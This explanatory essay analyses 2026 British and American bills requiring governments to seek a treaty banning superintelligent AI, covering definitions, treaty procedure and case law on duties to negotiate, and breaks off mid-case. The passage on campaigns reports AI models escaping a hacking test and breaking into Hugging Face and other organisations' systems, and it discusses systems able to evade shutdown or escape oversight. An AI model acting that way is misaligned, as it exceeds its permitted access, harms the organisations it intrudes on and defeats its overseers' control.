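# Legal duties on governments to seek a treaty banning superintelligent AI

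## Superintelligence bans and how treaties are made

A duty to seek a treaty is a rule of national law that requires a government to try to obtain an international agreement. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States put forward bills that would commit their governments to seek a treaty banning artificial superintelligence (ASI) worldwide. ASI is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, such as research, planning, programming and persuasion. Both bills would also ban ASI domestically.

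The international part is there because a national ban stops only what happens on that nation's soil. Under clause 38 of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the British proposal drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, nobody commits an offence "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". A company could therefore move its whole operation abroad and carry on, and if it built a system that could harm people everywhere, people in Britain would still be at risk. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that the risk ends only when no actor anywhere in the world builds ASI, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement".

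### What the ban would cover

There is no agreed definition of ASI, and proposed definitions differ on how far it must surpass humans and at how many tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, sets a higher bar by requiring ASI to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed every human at most cognitive tasks but was poor at teaching small children would be ASI under Hardin's definition but not under the treaty proposal's.

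Other drafters define the systems by the harm they could cause rather than by comparison with people. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* sets out an amendment on emergency shutdown powers that covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system could meet that definition even if it were worse than people at many things.

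In a written answer in December 2025, the British minister Kanishka Narayan described "considerable debate and uncertainty" around artificial superintelligence (ASI), but said the government must take the possibility of its development seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A government with a legal duty to seek a ban would have to negotiate the definition of ASI with other states, whatever definition its own statute used.

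### Why developers race

AI companies keep building even when their own leaders warn of disaster, and the usual explanation is that each expects a rival to reach superintelligence first. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, wrote for PoliticsHome that companies are "recklessly racing" towards superintelligence. States have a similar motive. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority for national and economic security, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

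The first developer to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) expects revenue and, if it is a state, a military advantage. If the system escapes control, the harm falls on everyone, including those who held back. So a developer that stops alone gives up its share of the gain but still faces most of the danger. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 50% chance of building ASI within some period. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one drops out, it falls to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. These numbers are invented, and real developers are neither equal nor independent. If the leader stops, and the others had been copying its methods or chasing its results, its exit probably delays ASI more than this calculation suggests. A halt in the United States would therefore do more than a halt in Britain, but the United States would also give up more. *An International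 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the lost American lead as a drawback of stopping, but still treats racing as the greater risk.

How hard it is to end the race to superintelligence depends on whether the winner could control what it had built. Sobel thinks that nobody could, and that such a system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so no country could use it as a weapon. A government that believed this would have no reason to build one, and by stopping it would lose only the benefits of any other AI the ban covered. It would need a treaty mainly to be sure that other governments had reached the same conclusion. A government that expects to stay in control has a reason to sign and then cheat, because it thinks it would gain from winning. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that this kind of rivalry over AI could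 upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. No experiment can settle the question of control in advance, so a treaty would have to hold among governments that disagree about it.

Opponents of domestic controls also point out that rivals abroad would carry on. When the British government rejected the shutdown powers, the Cabinet Office told BBC News that blocking access would not prevent the development or misuse of systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). ControlAI opposes a unilateral American ban on datacentres. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, concludes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that any American ban must come with an international policy to prevent ASI everywhere. The duty in ControlAI's British draft follows the same reasoning.

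Campaigners had been calling for international action for a year before the bills were introduced. In September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines published *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, but did not specifically call for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* did so a month later. More than 71,000 people have signed it, calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test of their hacking abilities and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests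 and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, which Mondaq attributes to a misunderstanding with a testing partner about internet access. None of these models was superintelligent in the ordinary sense, so the incidents are better evidence of weak containment than of how near superintelligence is. They still influenced legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September, and within days more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back it, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

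### From negotiation to withdrawal

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It takes effect in stages and can fail at any of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapon, is a useful example because it has completed every stage.

Negotiation comes first and can continue indefinitely. Governments have to agree to negotiate, then agree on a forum and a mandate, and then on a text. Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva spent more than a decade on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention and finished it in September 1992. In January 1993, 130 states signed it in Paris within three days. A signature subject to ratification does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. Until the state ratifies or makes clear that it will not, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the state only to refrain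 from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. A treaty binds states, so a ban also needs national laws that bind companies and scientists. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, a month before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress passed the American equivalent in October 1998, eighteen months after the United States ratified. The ASI bills would create the domestic offence before any other country had agreed to a treaty.

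A treaty enters into force when it meets the conditions its negotiators wrote into it. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after its 65th ratification. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has still not entered into force after opening for signature in 1996. Negotiators of a superintelligence treaty would have to choose between the same two approaches. If they required only a small number of ratifications, the treaty could enter into force quickly, but perhaps without any of the countries that have the chips and the laboratories. If they required ratification by the United States and China, either country could prevent the treaty from entering into force.

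States can also leave treaties. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The same clause in a superintelligence ban would give other states little warning if the departing state already had the computers and engineers it needed.

### Who decides in London and Washington

In Britain, ministers control nearly all of the treaty process. They negotiate, sign and ratify treaties under the prerogative, the powers they hold without statute. Parliament has its say late, under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. A minister must normally lay a treaty before both Houses, with an explanatory memorandum, and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the Commons votes against ratification in that period, the minister can lay a statement of reasons, which starts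 another 21 sitting days. The Commons could delay a treaty indefinitely by voting against it in each new period. The Lords can only make the minister explain why the treaty should still be ratified. The act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and ministers can bypass the waiting period in exceptional cases. The Commons did not block any treaty in the act's first ten years.

Parliament has more power over the laws that implement a treaty. A treaty does not by itself change UK law, so ministers who need a new criminal offence have to ask Parliament to create it. Ministers usually decide whether to withdraw from a treaty, because the 2010 act does not cover withdrawal. In the *Miller* case of 2017, the Supreme Court did require an act of Parliament before Britain could give notice to leave the European Union, but its reason was that leaving would remove a source of domestic law and the rights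 that came with it.

The 2010 act lets the Commons block a treaty, but Parliament has no ordinary means of making ministers start negotiating one. A statutory duty to seek a treaty would fill that gap, at the stage where the legislature normally has least control.

In the United States, the President negotiates and signs treaties. The Constitution then requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can defeat a treaty when all 100 vote. If the Senate consents, the President decides whether to ratify the treaty, although people often say that the Senate ratifies it. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, to which it attached 28. It can also refuse consent, as it did in 1999 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, three years after President Clinton had signed it.

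The United States can enter an international agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve one by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. Presidents also conclude some agreements on their own authority, which suits commitments that need no new laws or funding. A ban on ASI would probably need both new laws and funding, so the House of Representatives would have a role too.

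The US Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Congress has since tried to restrict withdrawal from one treaty, with a December 2023 law that bars a President from taking the country out of NATO without either the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

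### Four ways to ask a government for a treaty

Legislators who want a treaty therefore have to get the executive to seek one. They can choose among four legal forms, which differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing.

A non-binding motion in the Commons or resolution of the Senate records an opinion but does not oblige the government to act. It can still matter, because it shows foreign governments whether a treaty is likely to get the votes it needs for ratification. The Senate's Vandenberg resolution of June 1948 encouraged President Truman to pursue collective defence pacts, and the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty ten months later. But Truman's officials had helped to shape the resolution, so the case does not show how a resolution affects an unwilling government.

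A statement of policy has the status of law because it is part of an act, but it usually names no official, deadline or step. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999, for instance, made it United States policy to seek continued negotiated reductions in Russian nuclear forces. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes its international provision in similar terms, as "setting the international policy of the United States" to pursue agreements against ASI. Officials who want to negotiate can cite such a provision when they ask for staff and time, but those who don't can reply that it leaves the timing and method to them.

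A binding duty to seek a treaty instructs a particular person to try. In ControlAI's draft, the Secretary of State "must seek to secure" the agreement. The Secretary of State would breach this duty by not trying, but not by failing to obtain a treaty, since that depends on other governments. It is hard to define how little effort counts as not trying.

Legislators can also give the government money or powers it wants on the condition that it negotiates. In 1983 Congress withheld funds for certain tests of anti-satellite weapons unless the President certified, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban on such weapons with the Soviet Union. Nobody has to go to court to enforce a condition like this, because the money is withheld until the government meets it. But the President, who wanted the tests, was responsible for certifying that the condition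 was met. British backbenchers can make little use of funding conditions, because only ministers can propose public spending. They could still attach a condition to a power, for example by letting ministers renew an emergency order against an AI company only after reporting to Parliament on the state of the talks.

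## The duty as written in the British and American bills

The British bill would place a binding duty on a named minister to try to obtain a worldwide ban. ControlAI's draft, in a copy from May 2026, has 42 clauses, four of which deal with international coordination. Clause 32 creates the duty to seek a treaty. Clauses 33 to 35 require meetings, emergency plans and annual reports, which are much easier to check than the duty itself.

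Most of the other clauses concern the domestic ban, but the treaty duty uses their definitions, so whatever counts as ASI under the ban also counts as ASI in the agreement the minister has to pursue.

### What the treaty would cover

Clause 3 defines an ASI system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the British armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition does not require general intelligence, so a narrow but devastating hacking system might qualify. A system that wrote better proofs than any mathematician would not qualify if it had no means of overcoming the British state.

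Nobody can safely find out whether a system could defeat an army by letting it try. The draft therefore also regulates "precursors", which inspectors could detect earlier:

- Precursor resources are measurable inputs to building ASI. The minister must include compute, meaning the capacity of chips and systems designed to speed up AI work.
- Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to ASI. The minister must list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it with little or no real human direction.
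- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible. The minister must list automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI.

Anyone in Britain who intentionally worked on a listed accelerant would face the same penalties as someone who built ASI. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

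Clause 32 requires the treaty to deal with precursors as well as ASI, so the British bill asks for much more than a promise not to build superintelligence. A government that thinks ASI is decades away could give up the right to build it and lose almost nothing, but restricting precursors such as automated AI research could affect its companies straight away.

The definition in clause 3 would also be awkward in negotiations, because it refers only to British institutions. Read literally, it would require the minister to seek a worldwide ban on systems that could overcome the British state. An adaptive American or French weapons system that could defeat British forces might meet the definition, although nobody would call it superintelligent. Other governments would presumably want a definition that protected them too. Clause 32 has no rule on whether an agreement with a different definition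 would satisfy the duty. A court or a select committee would probably accept a definition that covered roughly the same systems, but a treaty limited to AI that surpasses all humans at everything could omit some systems that clause 3 covers.

### The duty to seek an agreement

Under clause 32, the Secretary of State "must seek to secure an international agreement" whose principal purpose is to prohibit ASI worldwide and to monitor and restrict its precursors. Lawyers call a duty to try, rather than to succeed, an obligation of conduct. How hard the minister has to try depends partly on whether the wording implies good faith, which would require real negotiation rather than a token effort.

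Clause 1 of the draft lists "to secure demonstrable progress towards an international agreement" as one of the act's three purposes. Progress is a more modest aim than the worldwide ban in clause 32, but "secure" implies a result, while clause 32 requires only an attempt. A minister who tried hard and met nothing but refusals would have performed the duty in clause 32 without achieving the purpose in clause 1.

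A purpose clause doesn't normally create a duty, but courts can use it to interpret the duties that follow. Critics of an idle minister could argue that "seek" must mean making an effort that might produce visible progress. The minister could argue that Parliament wanted only progress, and that a working group or a joint statement was progress. The draft doesn't define the word, so I expect ministers to be comfortable with the minister's interpretation.

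Clause 32 then lists five things that the agreement "should include":

- a ban by all parties on developing, deploying and operating ASI;
- the monitoring and restriction of precursors;
- verification, inspection and enforcement good enough to give "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance";
- a way for other states to join later;
- a way for parties to adopt measures that induce outsiders to join.

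The word "should" gives the minister room to negotiate, which is necessary because no government can dictate a treaty to others. But a government could also sign an agreement without inspections and still argue that it had complied with clause 32. The draft would be stronger if it used "must" for verification, although the minister might then have to reject a weak treaty that was better than none.

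The provisions on later members suggest that the drafters expect a group of willing states to start a treaty, then put pressure on the rest or offer them incentives to join. Clause 32 sets no minimum number of parties, so an agreement between Britain and Canada would seem to qualify if it aimed at a worldwide ban. The MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister in September had a similar plan. According to Stan, they asked him to build "a coalition of the willing" and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an agreement. The G20 would at least bring the right governments together, since it includes both the United States and China.

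The term "international agreement" is also loose. The draft does not require the agreement to be legally binding, so a government with few other options might offer a political declaration, like the one that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the Bletchley Park AI summit in 2023. The references to parties, accession and enforcement suggest a binding treaty, but most of them are in the list of things that the agreement only "should" contain.

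### Developers abroad

Clause 38 limits the criminal offences to AI work for which "a substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. The offences therefore do not cover a company that does all its work in California or Shenzhen, though they could cover one that trains its models in Norway and manages the project from London.

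Only the draft's international clauses address developers like that, and much of the bill's value therefore depends on clauses that no minister can carry out alone.

### Meetings, plans and reports

Under clause 33, the minister must convene or co-convene at least one ministerial-level international meeting in each half of the calendar year. This is the most specific diplomatic obligation in the draft, and Britain has kept up that pace before, when it hosted the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and co-hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024. But the purpose of the meetings is to discuss risks and "options for their international control", and the minister could meet the duty without negotiating a treaty text. There is also no rule on who must attend, so meetings with a single other government would satisfy the clause.

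The minister must also engage with the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Beyond the alliance, the minister chooses which states and organisations to approach.

Clause 34 requires plans in case diplomacy comes too late. The minister must have them ready within six months of royal assent, when a bill becomes law. They must cover three situations: an AI system's precursor skills approach a dangerous level, somebody anywhere appears likely to build ASI, or somebody has built it or is building it. The plans must coordinate the armed forces, intelligence services and police, keep the government and critical infrastructure running, and provide for sharing information with allies and informing the public. The minister must review them at least once a year. Parliament receives a summary, and its Intelligence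 and Security Committee receives the full version.

The draft also requires an exercise every six months to test the plans, counted from the date the first plans "are published", but no clause requires the minister to publish them. Laying the summary before Parliament might count as publication, but a minister who wanted to avoid the exercises could argue that the six months had never begun.

The annual international report in clause 35 is the main way for Parliament to find out whether the minister is trying. It must assess the risks from abroad, including the supply of compute and attempts to evade the rules, and summarise the meetings held and the steps taken towards an agreement. The first report must also set out the government's negotiating objectives and assess the forums where it might pursue them. Later reports need not update the objectives or the assessment of forums, even after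 a change of government.

The minister can put sensitive material in a restricted annex. Clause 35 allows the minister to share the annex with foreign governments but does not require the minister to show it to the Intelligence and Security Committee, even though the committee would see the full emergency plans. That looks like an oversight. If the real state of the talks were in the annex, no parliamentarian would have a right to read it.

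Parliament might wait well over a year after the bill became law to learn what the government wanted from the negotiations. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, it would come into force at the end of May, leaving about a month to hold the first ministerial meeting. The emergency plans would be due by the end of August. The first reporting year would end on 29 February 2028, and the draft sets no deadline for laying the report before Parliament after that.

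### Why the Home Secretary?

British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so any Secretary of State can use them. Clause 36 of the draft specifies the Secretary of State for the Home Department (the Home Secretary). This choice makes sense for the domestic half of the bill, which covers inspections, suspension notices and emergency directions, because the Home Secretary already oversees policing and the domestic security service.

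Giving the duty to the Home Secretary makes less sense for a treaty. The Foreign Secretary runs the embassies and the diplomats, the prime minister would lead Britain's G20 presidency, and AI policy is now represented in Cabinet, as Sobel pointed out in his PoliticsHome article. None of these other ministers would have the duty. If the Foreign Office refused to spare any negotiators, the Foreign Secretary would not be in breach, and the Home Secretary could say that he or she had asked for them. Collective Cabinet responsibility would limit such buck-passing but would also make it hard for outsiders to see. The drafters could fix this by leaving "Secretary of State" undefined in the international clauses, or by placing the duty on the prime minister.

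### What the draft leaves out

Clause 32 has no deadline. A deadline for concluding a treaty would make little sense, since other governments could stall until it passed, but the minister controls when Britain starts seeking one. The draft could have required the minister to propose talks within six months, for example, or to circulate a treaty text within a year. All its dates apply to meetings, plans and reports, so a government could meet them without making a proposal to anyone.

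The draft also sets out no remedy for inaction. A company that ignored the act would face inspections and suspension notices, and its executives could face prison. If a Home Secretary ignored clause 32, the draft would provide only for an annual report, which the Home Secretary would write. It does not require a debate or vote on that report, or assign an independent body to check it. Anyone who wanted a court to intervene would have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging unlawful decisions by public bodies.

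The draft also has no rule for when talks fail. If Washington and Beijing both refused to take part, the duty would continue unchanged until Parliament repealed it. The minister would not have to try another forum or a smaller coalition. The domestic ban would also stay in force. Supporters may well want this, because otherwise other states could end the ban by breaking off talks. Opponents could fairly reply that Britain would be bound alone until Parliament passed a new law.

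Clause 32 requires the minister to seek an agreement, but if negotiations succeed, there is no express duty to sign the agreement, lay it before Parliament or ratify it. The word "secure" probably implies some of these duties.

The draft does not mention China, and it includes the United States only as a member of the Five Eyes. A minister who did the minimum would therefore talk to the United States but not to China. I think this is the most serious omission, because a treaty without China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most. One reason to leave names out of a statute is that a country could demand more in return for its agreement if it knew a British minister was legally obliged to seek it. Another is that the list of leading AI powers may change. But the draft already singles out the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which China does not belong, and Chinese officials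 could easily regard a treaty text that came out of its meetings as an attempt to contain China. Replacing the alliance with "the states in which the most advanced AI development takes place" would avoid this problem without naming any country.

### The wording since May

ControlAI wrote the draft with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and published the bill on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Two legal commentaries from that month, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), quote the definition of ASI with "capability" where the May copy has "capabilities", which makes no practical difference. The published bill seems to keep the treaty duty, because Pinsent Masons describe a duty to seek international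 agreement with a view to a global ban on developing, deploying and operating ASI. Parliament lists the measure as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without "Security" in the title.

The May copy has some incorrect cross-references that a final version would need to fix. Clause 34 refers readers to clause 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", but the definition is in clause 35. Clause 20 sets a fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but 13(7) is about the minister's own reviews, and the offence is in 13(9). Mistakes like these often happen when drafters renumber clauses.

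An MP who is not a minister can introduce a bill, known as a private member's bill, with only a title and supply the text later. The official Commons text is therefore whichever version Sobel submits for second reading, the first full debate on a bill.

### The American clause

The American bill has a much shorter international provision. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the provision makes it United States policy "to pursue international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" in order to prevent the development of ASI anywhere in the world.

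Accounts of the bill differ on whether it orders the government to seek international agreements. The bill would "direct the U.S. to pursue" agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In the release's list of provisions, however, the bill only sets "the international policy of the United States". According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would direct "U.S. policy toward international agreements". *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, goes furthest, describing an instruction to the government to reach agreements with other countries on AI safety standards.

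The sponsors' list is the best guide of these, and it suggests that the international provision is a declaration rather than a command. The sponsors rewrote other parts of the list between announcing the bill and introducing it, but left the international item unchanged. That item mentions no official who must act and no date. If the operative sentence in the bill were "the President shall pursue", the provision would be a command, however the summaries described it.

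The list of methods weakens the provision further. A President could tighten export controls or coordinate with allies, open no talks with any rival, and still claim to be following the policy. This could easily happen, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a bipartisan push in Congress that month for stricter controls on chip sales to China. Such controls might slow Chinese developers, but they do not commit American developers to anything and could make Beijing less willing to negotiate.

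The sponsors narrowed their definition of ASI during September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that ordinary chatbots already come close to that. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they defined ASI as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their release. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

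The American definition would be easier to put in a treaty than the British one, because it refers to humans in general and mentions the American government only as an example. But if both bills passed, the two governments would start by seeking international bans on different systems. A hacking system that could cripple the British police but did nothing else well would be ASI under the British draft but probably not under the American bill.

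The American bill's domestic provisions go well beyond the British bill. According to HK01, they would ban anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding ASI, and extend the ban to systems with dangerous traits such as evading shutdown commands or recursively improving themselves. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold in the House version as 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, a figure the department's head would adjust every year.

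| | British draft (May 2026 copy) | American bill (sponsors' summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The Home Secretary | The United States, with no named official |
| Verb | "must seek to secure" | "pursue", as a statement of policy |
| Aim | An international agreement to prohibit ASI worldwide and to monitor and restrict its precursors | International agreements, allied coordination and policies such as export controls, to prevent ASI anywhere in the world |
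| Reporting | Annual report to Parliament, with negotiating objectives in the first one | None mentioned |
| Remedy for inaction | None | None mentioned |

### Progress in Parliament and Congress

Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to make the case for a new law and lets one opponent reply. Members often use the procedure to voice an opinion rather than in "a serious attempt to get a bill passed", according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)*. The government had already ruled out supporting the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that day.

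The letter to the prime minister three days later showed that the bill had support beyond the usual campaigners. Stan reported that its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others.

The Commons scheduled the second reading for Friday 13 November 2026. On Fridays set aside for private members' bills, those chosen in the annual ballot come before Ten Minute Rule bills. If MPs have not reached a bill by 2.30 pm, a single objection stops it from advancing that day. The sponsor can name another date, but objections can keep blocking the bill until the parliamentary session ends and the bill falls. If the bill passed second reading, it would still need the government's help to authorise spending on inspectors and summits. Mondaq's *AI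 Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to get much further without government support.

In the United States, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither committee specialises in treaties, which in the Senate belong to the Foreign Relations Committee. The international provision may therefore get little expert attention, especially as the bills also contain a ban, a pause and a new cabinet department. The subheading of Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) is about the department.

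In September Pinsent Masons thought the American bill unlikely to make progress, because President Trump opposed its aims and Republicans controlled Congress. The elections of 3 November changed only the second of these conditions. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and take control in January 2027. The day after the elections, Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and an ASI ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1".

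The existing bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Under current Senate rules, most bills still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The treaty provision might attract votes that the pause could not, and its sponsors could introduce it separately.

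Pinsent Masons also report that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. If any of those bills include a duty to seek a treaty, their sponsors could agree on a single definition of ASI before their governments have to negotiate one.

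## What a duty to negotiate requires

Anyone trying to hold a Home Secretary to clause 32 of the British draft would have to distinguish a real attempt to obtain a treaty from a sham. International courts have dealt with a similar problem since 1931, because governments that have promised to negotiate with each other often end up disputing whether the other side ever meant to. Lawyers call this kind of obligation between states a duty to negotiate.

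The courts first determine whether a government has accepted an obligation of result, which requires a stated outcome, or an obligation of conduct, which requires an effort. A builder who agrees to deliver a house has an obligation of result and breaks the agreement if there is no house, however hard he worked. A surgeon has an obligation of conduct, so if the patient dies, the surgeon has breached it only if he failed to operate with proper care.

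The British draft contains both kinds of duty. Clause 33 requires two ministerial meetings a year, which are easy to verify, while clause 32 requires only an effort. Sobel seems to accept this limit, since he conceded in PoliticsHome that the draft "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement".

A breach of an obligation of conduct is hard to spot because talks that fail when the other side refuses can look, from outside, exactly like talks that a minister wanted to fail. The legal standard for telling them apart is good faith, and most of what it requires comes from four cases.

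### Negotiating without having to agree

In the 1920s Lithuania and Poland both claimed Vilna, now Vilnius, which a Polish general had occupied in October 1920. The railway from Vilna to the Baltic port of Libau had been an important trade route under the Russian Empire, but after the occupation a section between the two countries stayed closed for more than ten years.

In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that Poland and Lithuania start direct negotiations "as soon as possible". Both accepted, but when their delegates met at Königsberg in 1928 they did not agree on the railway. Lithuania later declared that it would keep its part of the line closed as a peaceful reprisal until an arbitrator or a court had settled who owned Vilna. Poland argued that Lithuania, by accepting the League's recommendation, had undertaken to reach an agreement as well as to negotiate,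 and so had to reopen the line.

The League put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931), the judges held that the two governments had to not only start negotiations but also pursue them "as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements". But an obligation to negotiate did not include an obligation to agree, so Poland could not use the League's recommendation to get the railway reopened. The judges were unanimous, and The Spectator's *Equal Justice* (1931) reported that the Polish judge had voted with the rest.

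By the same reasoning, a Home Secretary who tried hard and failed would not have breached the duty. The opinion is less helpful for recognising a breach. The League had asked only whether Lithuania had to reopen the line, so the judges never decided whether Lithuania had negotiated as far as possible.

### Meaningful talks

The International Court of Justice, which replaced the Permanent Court after the Second World War, did find in 1969 that talks between West Germany and its neighbours Denmark and the Netherlands over dividing the North Sea bed had fallen short of the duty to negotiate. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to draw the boundaries by equidistance, with every point on a boundary equally far from the two coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards between the other two, the lines would have met a short way out to sea and left Germany with a small wedge of seabed.

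The three governments negotiated in 1965 and 1966 without success. They then asked the Court which rules applied and undertook to draw the boundaries themselves under those rules. According to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the Court rejected the Danish and Dutch position by 11 votes to 6. It held that the parties had to agree on the boundaries, on equitable principles, and that going through "a formal process of negotiation" was not enough. The talks had to be "meaningful", which they would not be if either side "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it".

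The earlier talks had not met that standard. Denmark and the Netherlands believed that the law required equidistance, so they saw no reason to change their position. The Court did not accuse them of dishonesty. A government can therefore fail to meet the standard while sincerely believing that it is right, and a critic need not prove a hidden motive. For example, a Home Secretary who rejected every amendment out of certainty that only a total and immediate ban would be safe could fail the test without wanting to sabotage the talks.

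Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands could compromise on anything, but the British clause 32 fixes the aim, so the Home Secretary can't trade away the worldwide ban. Any compromise would have to be on the other terms, which still leaves a great deal to negotiate: how the treaty defines ASI, how much compute it allows, how soon the limits apply and who carries out the inspections.

The consequences for Denmark and the Netherlands were mild. The Court expected the parties to negotiate again on the basis of its judgment, and in January 1971 the three countries signed treaties that gave Germany more seabed than equidistance would have done. But the obstacle to agreement had been a mistaken view of the law, which judges could correct. If the United States or China refuses an ASI ban because it expects to win the race, no court can remove that objection by correcting a legal mistake.

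### Proving bad faith

The fullest account of good faith comes from a dispute over the name of a former part of Yugoslavia. VanHofwegen's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* explains that the state applied to join the United Nations in 1992 as the "Republic of Macedonia", and Greece objected because the region of Macedonia extends into Greece. The United Nations admitted the state under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", until the two countries settled the dispute.

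In 1995 Greece and Macedonia (now North Macedonia) signed an Interim Accord. Both agreed to keep negotiating over Macedonia's name under the United Nations Secretary-General, and Greece agreed not to block Macedonia from joining international organisations under its provisional name. Greece opposed Macedonia's admission to NATO anyway when the alliance's leaders met in Bucharest in April 2008, and Macedonia sued.

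Greece replied that Macedonia had broken the Accord first, by negotiating in bad faith. It said the talks had always aimed for a single name for all uses, but Macedonia had started pressing for a name for use only with Greece, while persuading other countries to recognise it under its constitutional name. Greece argued that this defeated the purpose of the negotiations, and it also accused Macedonia of being inflexible.

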